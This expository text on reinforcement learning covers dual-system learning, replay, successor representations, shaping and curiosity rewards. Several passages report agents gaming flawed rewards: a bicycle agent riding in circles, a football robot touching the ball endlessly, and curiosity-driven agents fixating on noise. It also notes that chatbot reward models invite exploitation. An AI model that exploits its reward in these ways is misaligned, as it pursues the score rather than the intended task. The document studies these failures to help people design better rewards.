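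Early in training, the planner is the more reliable system. It can combine everything the animal has seen, while a stored value becomes accurate only as predictions pass back from one state to the next. Both systems improve with experience, but the planner keeps some error because a brain can search a large tree only approximately. In an invented example, the variance of the planner's estimate after *n* runs is 0.1 + 0.5/*n*, and that of the stored value is 2/*n*. After 5 runs, the planner is more reliable (0.2 against 0.4). After 50 runs, the stored value is more reliable (0.04 against 0.11), so the animal acts from habit.

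This explains why long training produces habits, and why an action close to the reward tends to stay goal-directed for longer, since there is less to search. Other researchers think the choice of system depends on effort, and that the brain plans only when planning improves decisions enough to justify it. Some psychologists describe moral judgement as a conflict between the same two systems.

To compare reliabilities, the brain needs some measure of each system's mistakes. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, using reward prediction errors to measure the reliability of the model-free system and state prediction errors to measure that of the model-based system. A state prediction error occurs when an action leads somewhere unexpected, even if the new place is just as good.

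### The two-step task

In devaluation experiments, researchers test a rat once or twice after weeks of training. They wanted a task that would show on every trial which system a person was using, and in 2011 Nathaniel Daw, Samuel Gershman and others published one that became standard.

On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols, 1 and 2. Symbol 1 leads to screen X 70% of the time and to screen Y 30% of the time, and symbol 2 does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, whose probabilities of paying out drift slowly. Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose a person chooses symbol 1, lands on screen Y and wins.

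A model-free learner credits the choice that preceded the win. If every value started at 0.5 and the win raises the value of symbol 1 to 0.75, the learner chooses symbol 1 again. A model-based learner credits screen Y and works out which symbol is more likely to lead back there. If Y is now worth 0.75 and X is worth 0.5, symbol 1 is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and symbol 2 is worth 0.675, so the learner switches to symbol 2 even though the win followed symbol 1.

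| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare transition, win | Repeats | Switches |
| Common transition, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no win | Switches | Repeats |

People's choices fell between the two accounts' predictions. They were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, as the model-free account predicts, but the effect was smaller when the transition had been rare. Researchers had expected activity in the striatum to follow model-free prediction errors, but it reflected both kinds of value.

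One criticism is that planning barely improves a person's chance of winning in this task. If the best symbol on one screen wins 60% of the time and the best on the other wins 50%, the right first choice raises that chance only from 53% to 57%. Someone who is able to plan might therefore reasonably decide that it isn't worth the effort.

A more serious problem is that purely model-based learners can also produce the mixed pattern if they misunderstand the task, as Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed in 2020. When they explained the task more fully, people's choices became mostly model-based. When another group withheld the explanation at first, people started out model-free. Only a minority learned to plan from experience, but planning increased strongly once the experimenters described the task's structure. The task therefore seems to measure largely how well people understand it.

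Conversely, researchers can mistake a model-free learner for a planner if its state includes what happened on the last trial, because the learner can then acquire a habit such as "after a win on Y, choose symbol 2". Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond simple dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, warn more generally that dividing learning into two systems can distort the questions researchers ask.

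### Imagined and replayed experience

Sutton's Dyna, from around 1990, gets some of the benefits of planning without searching a tree when it chooses an action. After each real step, the program corrects its stored value in the usual way and records in its model what the action led to. It then picks a state and action it has tried before, uses the model to predict the outcome, and corrects the stored value as if that outcome had just happened. Guidi and colleagues describe a version called Dyna-Q, which generates a fixed number of simulated experiences for every real one.

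In the devaluation example, a Dyna learner whose model shows that the pellets are now worthless could simulate the three unrewarding runs, then turn left on its first real run. Without time to simulate them, it would turn right like any other Q-learner. So an agent that always acts on stored values can look habitual or goal-directed, depending on how long it had to plan beforehand.

Experience replay uses stored real steps instead of imagined ones. It was an important part of the DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games from the screen. But old records contain old rewards, so replaying a memory of pellets worth 4 would strengthen the mistake unless the program also updated the stored rewards.

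Brains have something similar. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, contains neurons that each fire when a rat is in a particular place. When the rat pauses or sleeps, these neurons often fire again in the order of a route it has run, but many times faster. After a reward, they often fire in reverse order, which is efficient for a TD learner. If the rat in the maze has just found the pellets for the first time, replaying B and then A raises the value of the right turn at both junctions. Replaying A first raises it only at B, and A's value doesn't change until a second pass.

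Hippocampal replay matters for learning, since rats learn a maze more slowly when experimenters interrupt the bursts of activity that contain it. Replay may be closer to Dyna than to a stored recording, because some sequences join routes that the rat has never run in one go. However, the sequences alone do not show that the brain uses them to correct its value estimates, because replay could also help to store memories or plan the next route.

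### Predicting places instead of rewards

Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation in 1993 as a compromise between stored values and a full model. For each state, the learner stores how often it expects to visit every other state, with later visits discounted. If M(*s*, *x*) is this number for visits to *x* starting from *s*, and R(*x*) is the reward found at *x*, then

V(*s*) = Σ M(*s*, *x*) R(*x*)

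where the sum runs over all states. The learner can acquire M by ordinary TD learning, with arrival at *x* taking the place of a reward of 1:

δ*ₓ* = 1(*s*′ = *x*) + γM(*s*′, *x*) − M(*s*, *x*)

The term 1(*s*′ = *x*) equals 1 if the next state is *x* and 0 otherwise.

For a rat that always goes right twice, a right turn at A leads to one visit to B and 0.9 discounted visits to the pellets. The pellets are worth 4, so the turn is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. When the pellets become worthless, the turn's value immediately falls to 0 and the rat goes left, so the learner passes the devaluation test without searching a tree. Some researchers propose that dopamine neurons carry separate predictions of food and water, which would work on the same principle.

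The successor representation's weakness is that M describes the old behaviour. If someone now puts food worth 5 in the left arm at B, a planner would give a right turn at A a value of 4.5, but the successor representation still gives 0 because M includes no visits to that arm. If a door closes between A and B, its values will also be wrong until the learner experiences the change. People show a milder version of this pattern. In experiments that Ida Momennejad and colleagues published in 2017, they adjusted to both kinds of change to some extent, but better to changed rewards than to changed routes. This suggests that people combine something like a successor representation with some planning or replay.

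### Agents that search and then remember

Many current programs use stored values inside the planning process, so they do not need to decide which system controls behavior. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games, learns its own model of the game. To choose a move, it uses the model to try out sequences of moves, spending more time on the promising ones. It stops before the end of the game, and a neural network estimates the value of the position it has reached. The program then learns to predict the search's choice of moves and the eventual result, so later searches start from better guesses.

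This makes long searches unnecessary, but the plan depends on the value at the point where the search stops. In the maze, a learner that looked one step ahead and then used the old value of B would still turn right for the worthless pellets.

The Dreamer programs build more directly on Dyna. They train an actor and a critic on sequences generated by a learned model, and one of them learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering also do extra computation when making a choice, but usually without a separate model of the world.

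### Working memory and habit without value

Researchers have usually treated habits as model-free values. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, argues that in at least one kind of task, people's slow learning doesn't track value at all. She analysed seven datasets from 594 participants, including children and people with schizophrenia.

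In six of the datasets, people learned which of three keys went with each picture. Feedback was always truthful. Each block had two to six pictures, each shown 10 to 15 times. When there were only two or three pictures, people learned the answers quickly, evidently by holding them in working memory, which keeps a few items available for a short time. With more pictures, they learned gradually. Earlier models attributed this gradual learning to value learning.

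Collins tested that idea by looking at mistakes. Every picture had two wrong keys. Suppose someone has wrongly pressed the left-hand key three times for a cow, and the right-hand key once. A value learner has more evidence against the left-hand key, so its next mistake should more often be the right-hand key. People behaved this way when there were few pictures. In four of the five datasets with six-picture blocks, past mistakes no longer seemed to affect which wrong key people chose. In two datasets, late mistakes even tended to be ones they had already made more often.

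Removing learning from errors was not enough to make the value model fit. The models mix the two processes, and working memory still has some influence with six pictures. It steers choices away from recent errors, so the simulated learners avoided old mistakes better than the real people did. Something else must have counteracted this effect in people.

Collins therefore replaced the value learner with a habit process that strengthens whatever the person does:

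H ← H + α(1 − H)

H is the strength of the link between a picture and a key, and α is the learning rate. A value learner uses the same rule, except that the 1 becomes 0 after an error. If the strength starts at ⅓ and α is 0.1, pressing a wrong key lowers a value to 0.30 but raises a habit to 0.40. (In the best-fitting model, people learned at different rates from correct and incorrect feedback.)

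This combination fitted all six datasets better than working memory plus value learning did, on a measure that penalises extra parameters. It also reproduced the pattern of mistakes. Collins tried adding forgetting, a preference for particular keys, and a preference for keys that were correct for many pictures to the value model, but none of these additions made it perform as well. The habit account also fitted better in the seventh dataset, in which 34 people received feedback that was sometimes misleading.

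On its own, the habit process only repeats earlier choices, so it performed at chance in Collins's simulations of a choice between two options. When it shared control with a simple memory of the last outcomes, memory picked the better option more often and the habit process repeated those choices. The combined behavior looked much like value learning, which may be why researchers had mistaken it for that.

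Other recent work suggests a role for memory. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* used AI to search for programs that predict people's choices among four options. The program it found seemed to adjust the chosen option's value gradually, but a simpler rule that replaced the old value with the latest reward worked equally well. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* that successful models of a large human dataset needed flexible memories, not just a few running averages of reward.

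There is still evidence for slow value learning. Bera, Fengler and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*, used a version of the picture task that ended with a surprise test. People chose which of two pictures from different blocks had brought more reward, long after they could have held the answers in working memory. The researchers fitted a model with value learning to both choices and response times during training, and its values predicted the later choices of 87 healthy participants to within about two percentage points on average.

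People could not answer that question directly from a habit that ignores outcomes. They might still answer it indirectly, because a picture they learned easily would have both a strong habit and many rewards. Bera and colleagues did not compare their model with Collins's, so the test does not decide between them. *Neural decision dynamics underlying reinforcement learning and working memory* (Pedersen, Frogner and colleagues, 2026) reports brain recordings from 510 people, but these do not decide between the models either. The influence of slowly learned values on the signal before a response grew with the number of pictures, but habit strengths would rise along with those values in most trials.

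Collins accepts that value learning may contribute more in other tasks, and that a model with all three processes can reproduce the mistakes, although it fitted less well. Her result is strong evidence about how people learn which key goes with which picture, but it provides little evidence about a long maze, where someone must connect an early turn with a reward many steps later and a short memory would not reach back far enough.

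Copying one's own choices can also be a reasonable design. MuZero trains its move-predicting network to match the move probabilities produced by its search, whether or not it won the game, much as the habit process copies choices that working memory has guided. The difference is that MuZero also has a separate value network that learns from results. Without some such component to guide its choices, a program that copied itself would strengthen its mistakes as readily as its successes.

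## Shaping and the design of rewards

A learner that adjusts its behaviour after a reward must first get one. Thorndike's cats did so by clawing at everything, which soon led them to catch the loop that opened the box. But many useful behaviours almost never happen by accident. Suppose a robot must make ten correct choices in a row, each between two options, and receives a reward only at the end. If it chooses at random, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. A TD learner whose values start at zero learns nothing from the failed attempts before its first success.

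Skinner's answer was to reward something easier first and then gradually require more, which he called successive approximation. His 1938 book *The Behavior of Organisms* already reported experiments of this kind, but according to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), he first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943. He and his students were working on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill, on a secret wartime project to have pigeons control guidance systems. While they waited for government approval, they tried to teach a pigeon to bowl. Peterson's *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping* describes how Skinner detached the feeder's switch and worked it himself, rewarding the pigeon first for looking at the ball, then for touching it, and then for pecking it.

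Shaping works because behaviour varies. A pigeon that has earned food by looking at the ball spends more time near it, and sooner or later touches it. The trainer can then reward only touching. In the same way, someone could reward the robot for its first correct choice until it made that choice reliably, then require the first two, and so on. Each new step would have an even chance of happening on any attempt. If one reward were enough to make a choice reliable, the robot would need about 20 attempts to learn all ten.

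The word "shaping" seems to have first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article *How to Teach Animals*, which claimed that the new laboratory techniques got better results than the methods of professional animal trainers, with much less effort.

### What machine learning borrowed

Skinner's session with the pigeon combined three things that machine-learning researchers later separated. The bird started with an easier task, it received food that bowling itself would not have provided, and a person watched it and decided when to feed it.

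Machine learning designers borrow different parts of shaping from animal training. Some use a *curriculum*, which trains the agent on a series of easier tasks before the one they care about. In *reward shaping*, the task stays the same from the start, but the designer adds rewards for signs of progress. In machine learning, "shaping" on its own usually means this method. Other designers keep the human trainer, who watches the agent and gives evaluative feedback, for example by pressing a button.

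In Skinner's method, an animal trainer stops rewarding a pigeon for looking at the ball once the pigeon has begun to touch it, so the pigeon can no longer get rewards just by looking. In reward shaping, the reward added to a program often stays in force throughout training. Parr (2024) suggests one reason in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides. Constantly adjusting the rewards may be practical, or even satisfying, with a pet or a child, but it is less clear that anyone would want to do it with a robot.

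### When easier tasks help

In Solbach and Tsotsos (2025), *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design*, a simulated agent looked at two three-dimensional objects and had to decide whether they had the same shape. It earned +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Trained directly with PPO, the agent reached 94% accuracy when it could choose among six viewpoints, but it did no better than guessing with 12 to 96.

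They then divided the training into 13 lessons, which began with simple objects in the same orientation and ended with a mixture of everything. The agent reached about 98% with 12 viewpoints and 93% with 24, but still failed with 48. For a second curriculum, they used the results of an earlier experiment with people to decide which orientations should come first. The lessons on more complex objects began with pairs that differed by a 90° rotation instead of pairs in the same orientation. This agent reached 79% with 48 viewpoints. Neither curriculum worked with 72 or more viewpoints, or when the agent could move freely.

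These averages leave out training runs that failed because of unlucky starting values or because the agent suddenly forgot what it had learned, so they overstate how dependable the method is. The successful agents also solved the problem differently from people, who walked around and compared the objects from many positions. The best agent made 44.5% of its choices from a single location where it could see both objects at once and did not have to remember either.

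Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, worked out mathematically when practice on parts of a task saves time. In their model, a task combines several skills, each of which is a yes-or-no judgement about its own input. The learner has to acquire the skills and also discover how much weight each one deserves. An episode contains T judgements, and the learner adjusts itself only if it gets all of them right. The time needed to learn one skill alone is roughly proportional to

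2^(T−2) / (T − 2)

This is 4 when T is 6 and about 102 when T is 12, so doubling the length of the episode makes the skill take about 26 times as long.

If a learner goes straight to a task that combines two skills, its training time is roughly the time for one skill multiplied by

1 / [(*v*₁*w*₁)² + (*v*₂*w*₂)²]

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the weights the learner starts with, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights the task requires. The squares of each pair add up to 1. If both skills matter equally and the learner starts with the right weights, all four numbers are about 0.71 and the multiplier is 2. Practising the two skills separately would take just as long, so shaping gains nothing. But if the learner starts with weights of 0.1 and 0.995 and the task requires the reverse, the multiplier is about 50. Separate practice still takes only twice as long as one skill, plus a usually shorter period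 of learning to combine them.

Shaping should help most when success is rare and the learner starts out attending to the wrong things. Lee and colleagues connect this with evidence that people and rodents have biases towards certain features. They also added random noise to learning. When the noise mainly affected the weights, practising the skills first let the learner succeed in some conditions where direct training failed, but both methods failed when the noise in the skills themselves was large.

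The model assumes that the skills are independent, that separate parts of the learner acquire them, and that the task combines them in a weighted sum. This might describe a mouse that has to learn both what a light means and how to get water from a port. It fits Skinner's pigeon less well, because pecking a ball develops out of touching it and is not learned independently. Lee and colleagues leave tasks in which one skill leads to the next for later work. Curricula also help more in some areas of machine learning than in others. Lee and colleagues cite a survey that found only marginal gains on standard supervised-learning tests, and other work that found larger gains in reinforcement learning.

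### The bicycle that went in circles

In reward shaping, the designer adds an extra reward F to the task's own reward R. The designer trains the agent on R + F but still judges it by R alone. Shaping can fail because the best way to earn R + F may be a poor way to earn R.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

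A *positive reward cycle* is a loop that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain in reward, so the agent can gain more by repeating the loop than by finishing the task. Klassen's slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a small numerical example. A cyclist rides along a row of four points. Each step between neighbouring points has a reward of −1, and the final step from the last point to the goal has a reward of 100, so riding from the first point to the goal gives a total of 97. The designer then adds 3 to the reward for each forward step between points. A forward step now gives 2 and a backward step still gives −1, so going forwards and back again gives a net reward of 1. Riding straight to the goal gives 106, but without discounting, a cyclist who goes back and forth forever collects unlimited reward.

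Discounting can hide the mistake. With γ at 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 and riding to the goal about 103, so the best policy still finishes the task. With γ at 0.999, the loop is worth about 501 and the goal about 106, so looping is better. The same bonus could therefore look harmless until someone raised γ.

Parr describes a similar problem with a robot footballer. Its natural reward is for scoring, but goals are rare, so the designer also rewards it for getting the ball. The robot then stands next to the ball and touches it repeatedly, without trying to score. A smaller bonus might help, but it is hard to know in advance how small it has to be.

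The reward in Klassen's cyclist example needs a different fix. If every step forwards adds 3, every step back should subtract 3. With the penalty of 1 per step, going forwards then earns 2 and going back earns −4, so the loop totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this repair. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which says how promising the state seems. In Klassen's example, the potentials of the four points are 0, 3, 6 and 9. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives the added reward

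F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The theorem is that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

To prove it, take any path that starts at *s*₀ and continues through *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The discounted total of the added rewards is

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(*s*₁) and the second takes it away again. The second adds γ²Φ(*s*₂) and the third takes that away. After *n* steps, everything has cancelled except

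γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as the path gets longer. That leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends on where the agent started but not on what it did. Every policy's value at *s*₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the policies keep their order and the optimal policy stays optimal. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal for this reason.

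The earlier maze shows how the bonus can still help. With γ at 0.9, the right-hand route through junction B is worth 3.6 and the left-hand box is worth 2. Suppose the designer gives B a potential of 3, and gives A and both ends of the maze a potential of 0. Turning right at A now brings an immediate reward of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, more than the two pellets on the left. This gives a learner a reason to go right from its first try, even if it has never found the four pellets. Turning right at B then brings 4 pellets minus B's potential of 3, a net reward of 1. This later deduction cancels the early bonus, so the whole route is still worth 2.7 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.6.

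Parr says that people sometimes leave the discount factor, γ, out of the formula. Suppose γ is again 0.9 and an agent can move between a place with potential 0 and a place with potential 10. Without γ in the formula, the agent gains 10 on the way there and loses 10 on the way back. The loss comes one step later, so it counts for only 9, and each loop gives a net gain of 1. With γ included, the agent gains 9 and then loses 10, which also counts for 9, so the net gain is 0.

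Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Any added reward that does not have this form changes the best policy in at least one task. They used this result to explain several known "bugs" in shaping. A designer who knows how a particular environment works may still be able to show that a different bonus is safe there, but not that it is safe in every environment.

### Limits of the guarantee

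Under the theorem, a potential cannot change which policy is best, but it can slow learning. If it makes bad states look promising, the agent will spend time exploring them. The ideal potential is the true value of each state. Klassen points out that every state's remaining value is then zero, which makes learning easy, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train the agent.

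In practice, designers have to guess the potential. In one grid world, each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. In another grid world, the agent had to collect four flags in order and then go to the goal. If the designer expects the trip to take about 50 steps, their formula raises the potential by 10 for each flag. This resembles successive approximation, with the important difference that the bonuses are later subtracted from the agent's reward.

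In 2003, Eric Wiewiora proved that adding a potential to Q-learning with a table of values has the same effect on learning as starting every action's value at the potential of its state. The proof applies to agents that choose an action by comparing its value with the alternatives. This kind of shaping therefore only gives the agent a better first guess. It is still useful with neural networks, because a network's initial values are hard to set by hand.

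*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey of work up to August 2026, lists several conditions that are easy to break. One is that the last potential on a path must be the same however the episode ends, because no later term cancels it. Designers normally set it to zero. If the left-hand box in the maze had a potential of 5, turning left would be worth 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 and the agent would take the wrong box.

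Potentials can also change during training, for example because the program keeps improving its estimate of each state's value. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the terms still cancel if the program uses the first state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the next state's potential at the time the agent arrives. Experience replay can prevent this cancellation if the program updates the arrival potential of a stored step but keeps the old departure potential. Updating both avoids the mismatch, but the network then has to learn from rewards that keep changing, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can.

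Bahrpeyma also reports an experiment in which neural networks learned better when the same constant was added to every potential, although in the idealised theory this should make no difference. So shaping may leave the best policy unchanged in theory, while the agent's chance of finding it depends on details that the theorem leaves out.

The survey sorts methods by what they do to the task reward, which shows how little of the field the theorem covers.

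| Effect on the task reward | Example | Does the shaping theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to it | A bonus for novelty on top of a game's score | Yes, if the addition has the required form |
| Replaces it | A model of human preferences used to train a chatbot | No |
| Moves or relabels it | Dividing the score for a whole answer among its tokens | Not directly; the method needs its own proof |
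| Leaves it alone | A curriculum | No; the method changes something other than the reward |

Bahrpeyma also classifies each method by what makes it change during training, where its information comes from, and how strong a guarantee it has. The change can follow a fixed schedule or depend on the agent's experience, its measured performance, its progress through a plan, or a person's reactions. Guarantees range from a proof that the best policy stays the same to experimental evidence alone. Skinner's changes depended on what the pigeon was doing at the time, as a human trainer's feedback usually does. Methods with human trainers mostly replace the reward or use the feedback to adjust the policy directly, so the theorem does not cover them, just as it does not cover curricula. The categories are Bahrpeyma's own, and the survey covers only a selection of methods.

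The theorem's most serious limit is that it takes the task reward as given. If a football robot's designer made touching the ball the task itself, a good potential would only help the robot learn to touch it sooner. This matters for chatbots, whose developers have no separate formula for a good answer. Instead, a model trained on people's comparisons scores each answer, and that score serves as the task reward. Bahrpeyma warns that such a score can imperfectly represent what people want and create incentives that the learner exploits. The theorem can show that an added bonus preserves the highest-scoring policy, but it can't show that this policy gives good answers.

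### Animals that drifted away from the reward

The cycling agent did what its reward encouraged, but Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals commercially for exhibits, advertisements and television, found that animals sometimes did not. They had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), whose title plays on that of Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms*, describes the failures.

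One raccoon had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box for food. It easily learned to pick up a single coin but had trouble letting go, and would rub the coin against the inside of the box and pull it out again. When the Brelands required two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it brought no food, and the Brelands gave up the exhibit.

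The Brelands trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, with a reward for every four or five coins. At first a pig would run back eagerly for the next coin. Over weeks or months it began to drop the coin on the way, push it along with its snout and toss it in the air. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins some six feet, and did not earn enough food in a day. The same thing happened with pig after pig. The Brelands suspected that the pigs were not hungry enough, but making them hungrier strengthened the dropping, pushing and tossing.

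In another exhibit, chickens had to peck plastic capsules off a slide. About a fifth of them began to drag capsules into the cage and pound them on the floor, although this earned them no reward.

The Brelands used the term *instinctive drift* for cases where a trained act gave way to something the species naturally does with food, even though the natural behavior took more effort and delayed the reward. Pigs root for food, raccoons rub and wash it, and chickens hammer seed pods and insects. The law of effect predicts instead that a response that brings food at once will replace one that delays it.

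Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought the process was closer to Pavlovian conditioning. Before the food came, the animals had begun to respond to previously neutral objects with behaviour linked to food. On this reading, the coin came to predict food for the pig as the metronome had for Pavlov's dog, so the pig treated the coin like food. This would explain why the problem appeared only after successful training, since the coin first had to become a good predictor, and why hunger made it worse. It would also explain why the missing reward did not correct it, since a Pavlovian response can persist without producing a reward as long as food still follows the cue often enough.

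Such animals differ from programs that exploit a flawed reward, although people sometimes compare them because both learn something their trainers did not want. The Brelands' rule was sound, since only coins in the bank brought food, and the fault lay in the pig's response, because it kept rooting even though this lost it food. The bicycle agent learned correctly from a flawed rule that rewarded circling. A potential function would have removed the net gain from circling, but it could not have helped the pig, which already gained nothing by rooting.

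This difference helps designers diagnose an agent whose behaviour gets worse. If the reward it collects in training keeps rising, the reward function is probably at fault. If the reward falls too, the cause is more likely the learner or a change in its surroundings. After 18 million episodes, one of Solbach and Tsotsos's agents suddenly forgot what it had learned and its reward dropped to zero, although the rules had not changed. Like the pig, the agent lost reward, but the cause was different because the agent had no instinct to fall back on.

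The Brelands attributed their surprise partly to the assumptions that an animal enters the laboratory as a blank slate and that it can learn any response to any stimulus about equally well. A Q-learner whose table starts at zero nearly meets both assumptions, but a language model does not, because it begins reinforcement learning with strong tendencies from its earlier training on text. It could in principle drift back towards those tendencies at the expense of reward, as the pig did, but the Brelands' results cannot show whether it would.

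## Curiosity and other rewards from within

The Brelands' pigs played with coins that had come to predict food, but animals also work for things that have no connection with food. In 1950, Harry Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with a pin, a hook and a hasp. The monkeys got nothing for opening it, yet they learned to take it apart and kept doing so for days. When the experimenters later put food in the puzzle, the monkeys made more mistakes. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, describes a related 1954 experiment by Robert Butler and Harlow. Monkeys in dim quarters solved puzzles to look into the next room, and a toy train attracted them more than a bowl of fruit.

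These results were hard to explain with drive theory, which held that outcomes are rewarding because they reduce a bodily need such as hunger. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) explains that play and exploration seemed to occur spontaneously, as if the activity were its own reward. A drive theorist could add a drive to explore, but Robert White objected in 1959 that exploring doesn't relieve any shortage in the body. He proposed that animals and people have a need for competence and enjoy having an effect on their surroundings.

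Daniel Berlyne proposed that novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity arouse curiosity, according to the summary of his work in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026). He thought that people seek a moderate level of arousal. They look for information when uncertainty makes it too high, and for stimulation when it is too low.

### Three formulas for curiosity

Designers usually add an intrinsic reward, *i*, to the task's own reward:

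total reward = task reward + β*i*

where β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. The robot that had to make ten correct choices in a row learned nothing before its first success. An intrinsic reward would give it something to learn from in the meantime.

In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. The agent learns a model that predicts the next state, and its reward is the distance between the prediction *ŝ*′ and what actually happens:

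*i* = ‖*s*′ − *ŝ*′‖

This is the size of a state prediction error, not a TD error.

Schmidhuber soon proposed rewarding learning progress instead. If *e* is the model's error on a step, the reward is the amount by which learning from that step reduces it:

*i* = *e*(before learning) − *e*(after learning)

A simpler approach rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. If *n*(*s*) is the number of visits to state *s* so far, a common choice is

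*i* = 1/√*n*(*s*)

so the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

Learning progress is probably the closest of these to human curiosity. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), people seem to care more about how quickly their uncertainty falls than about the uncertainty itself.

### The noisy television

Suppose an agent can toss either of two coins. The first has two heads or two tails, and the agent doesn't know which. After one toss it knows, and the coin never surprises it again. The second coin is fair, so every toss is equally surprising and the agent learns nothing from it. An agent that gets reward for surprise will toss the fair coin forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent watching a screen full of static.

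Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, proved a general version of this for an ideal learner:

average surprise = information gain + irreducible noise

Information gain is what the agent learns about how its environment works. The noise term is the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew all the environment's rules. The first toss of the trick coin yields only information gain, and every toss of the fair coin yields only noise. Designers would like to reward information gain alone, but it is usually too hard to compute.

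The simple formula above can still reward a model for watching static, even though learning progress should avoid this trap because no model gets better at predicting static. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for a random pixel, the pixel turns out to be 1, and the model moves its prediction to 0.55. Its error on that image has fallen from 0.5 to 0.45, which counts as progress of 0.05, although the next image is as unpredictable as before.

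Hou, An and Du (2025) avoid this in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* by measuring the current model's error on an observation it has not yet learned from. A second network estimates the error that the previous version of the model would have made, and the reward is the difference between the two errors. For pure noise, the reward averages about zero. They tested the method on a simulated car whose controls included an action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The noise reduced the share of possible positions and speeds that the agent explored from 76.5% to 67.0%, a relative drop of 12.4%. Six rival methods lost between 33% and 86%, although four of them explored more than the new method when there was no noise.

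The method that lost the most came from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). It predicts only changes that the agent could have caused or that could affect the agent. It can therefore ignore a television that the agent has no control over, but not one that the agent can operate with a remote control.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compared several rewards on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the model's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps. A model that predicted grey for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07.

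| What the agent got reward for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error spent nearly all its time among the random patterns and learned nothing useful. Bhaskara and Wang's own method, in the last row, trains a second network to estimate how much of each error is irreducible and subtracts that amount. Random moves did well partly because the grid had no obstacles.

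The poor result from rewarding visits to rarely visited cells is surprising, because the reward for a noisy cell shrinks with each visit, as it does for any other cell. Bhaskara and Wang attribute it to the agent spreading its visits regardless of what it could learn, but the random walker also spent over half its time among the noisy cells towards the end. A visit count protects an agent only if it counts the right thing, since almost every random pattern would be new if the program counted images instead of cells.

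### From Atari games to language models

Video games with rare rewards were for years the standard test of exploration. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to avoid deadly obstacles and collect keys, and the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Counting visits to each screen is impractical when nearly every screen is slightly different. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) measured novelty by training one network to copy the output of another, whose random settings never changed. The copy's error is larger on unfamiliar screens, so it can serve as the reward.

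An agent with this bonus scored 8,152 on average, against 2,497 without a bonus and 4,753 for an average person. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen scored only 400. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict which room it would be in next. This randomness was not meant to trap the agent, but the prediction errors it caused kept earning reward, so the agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

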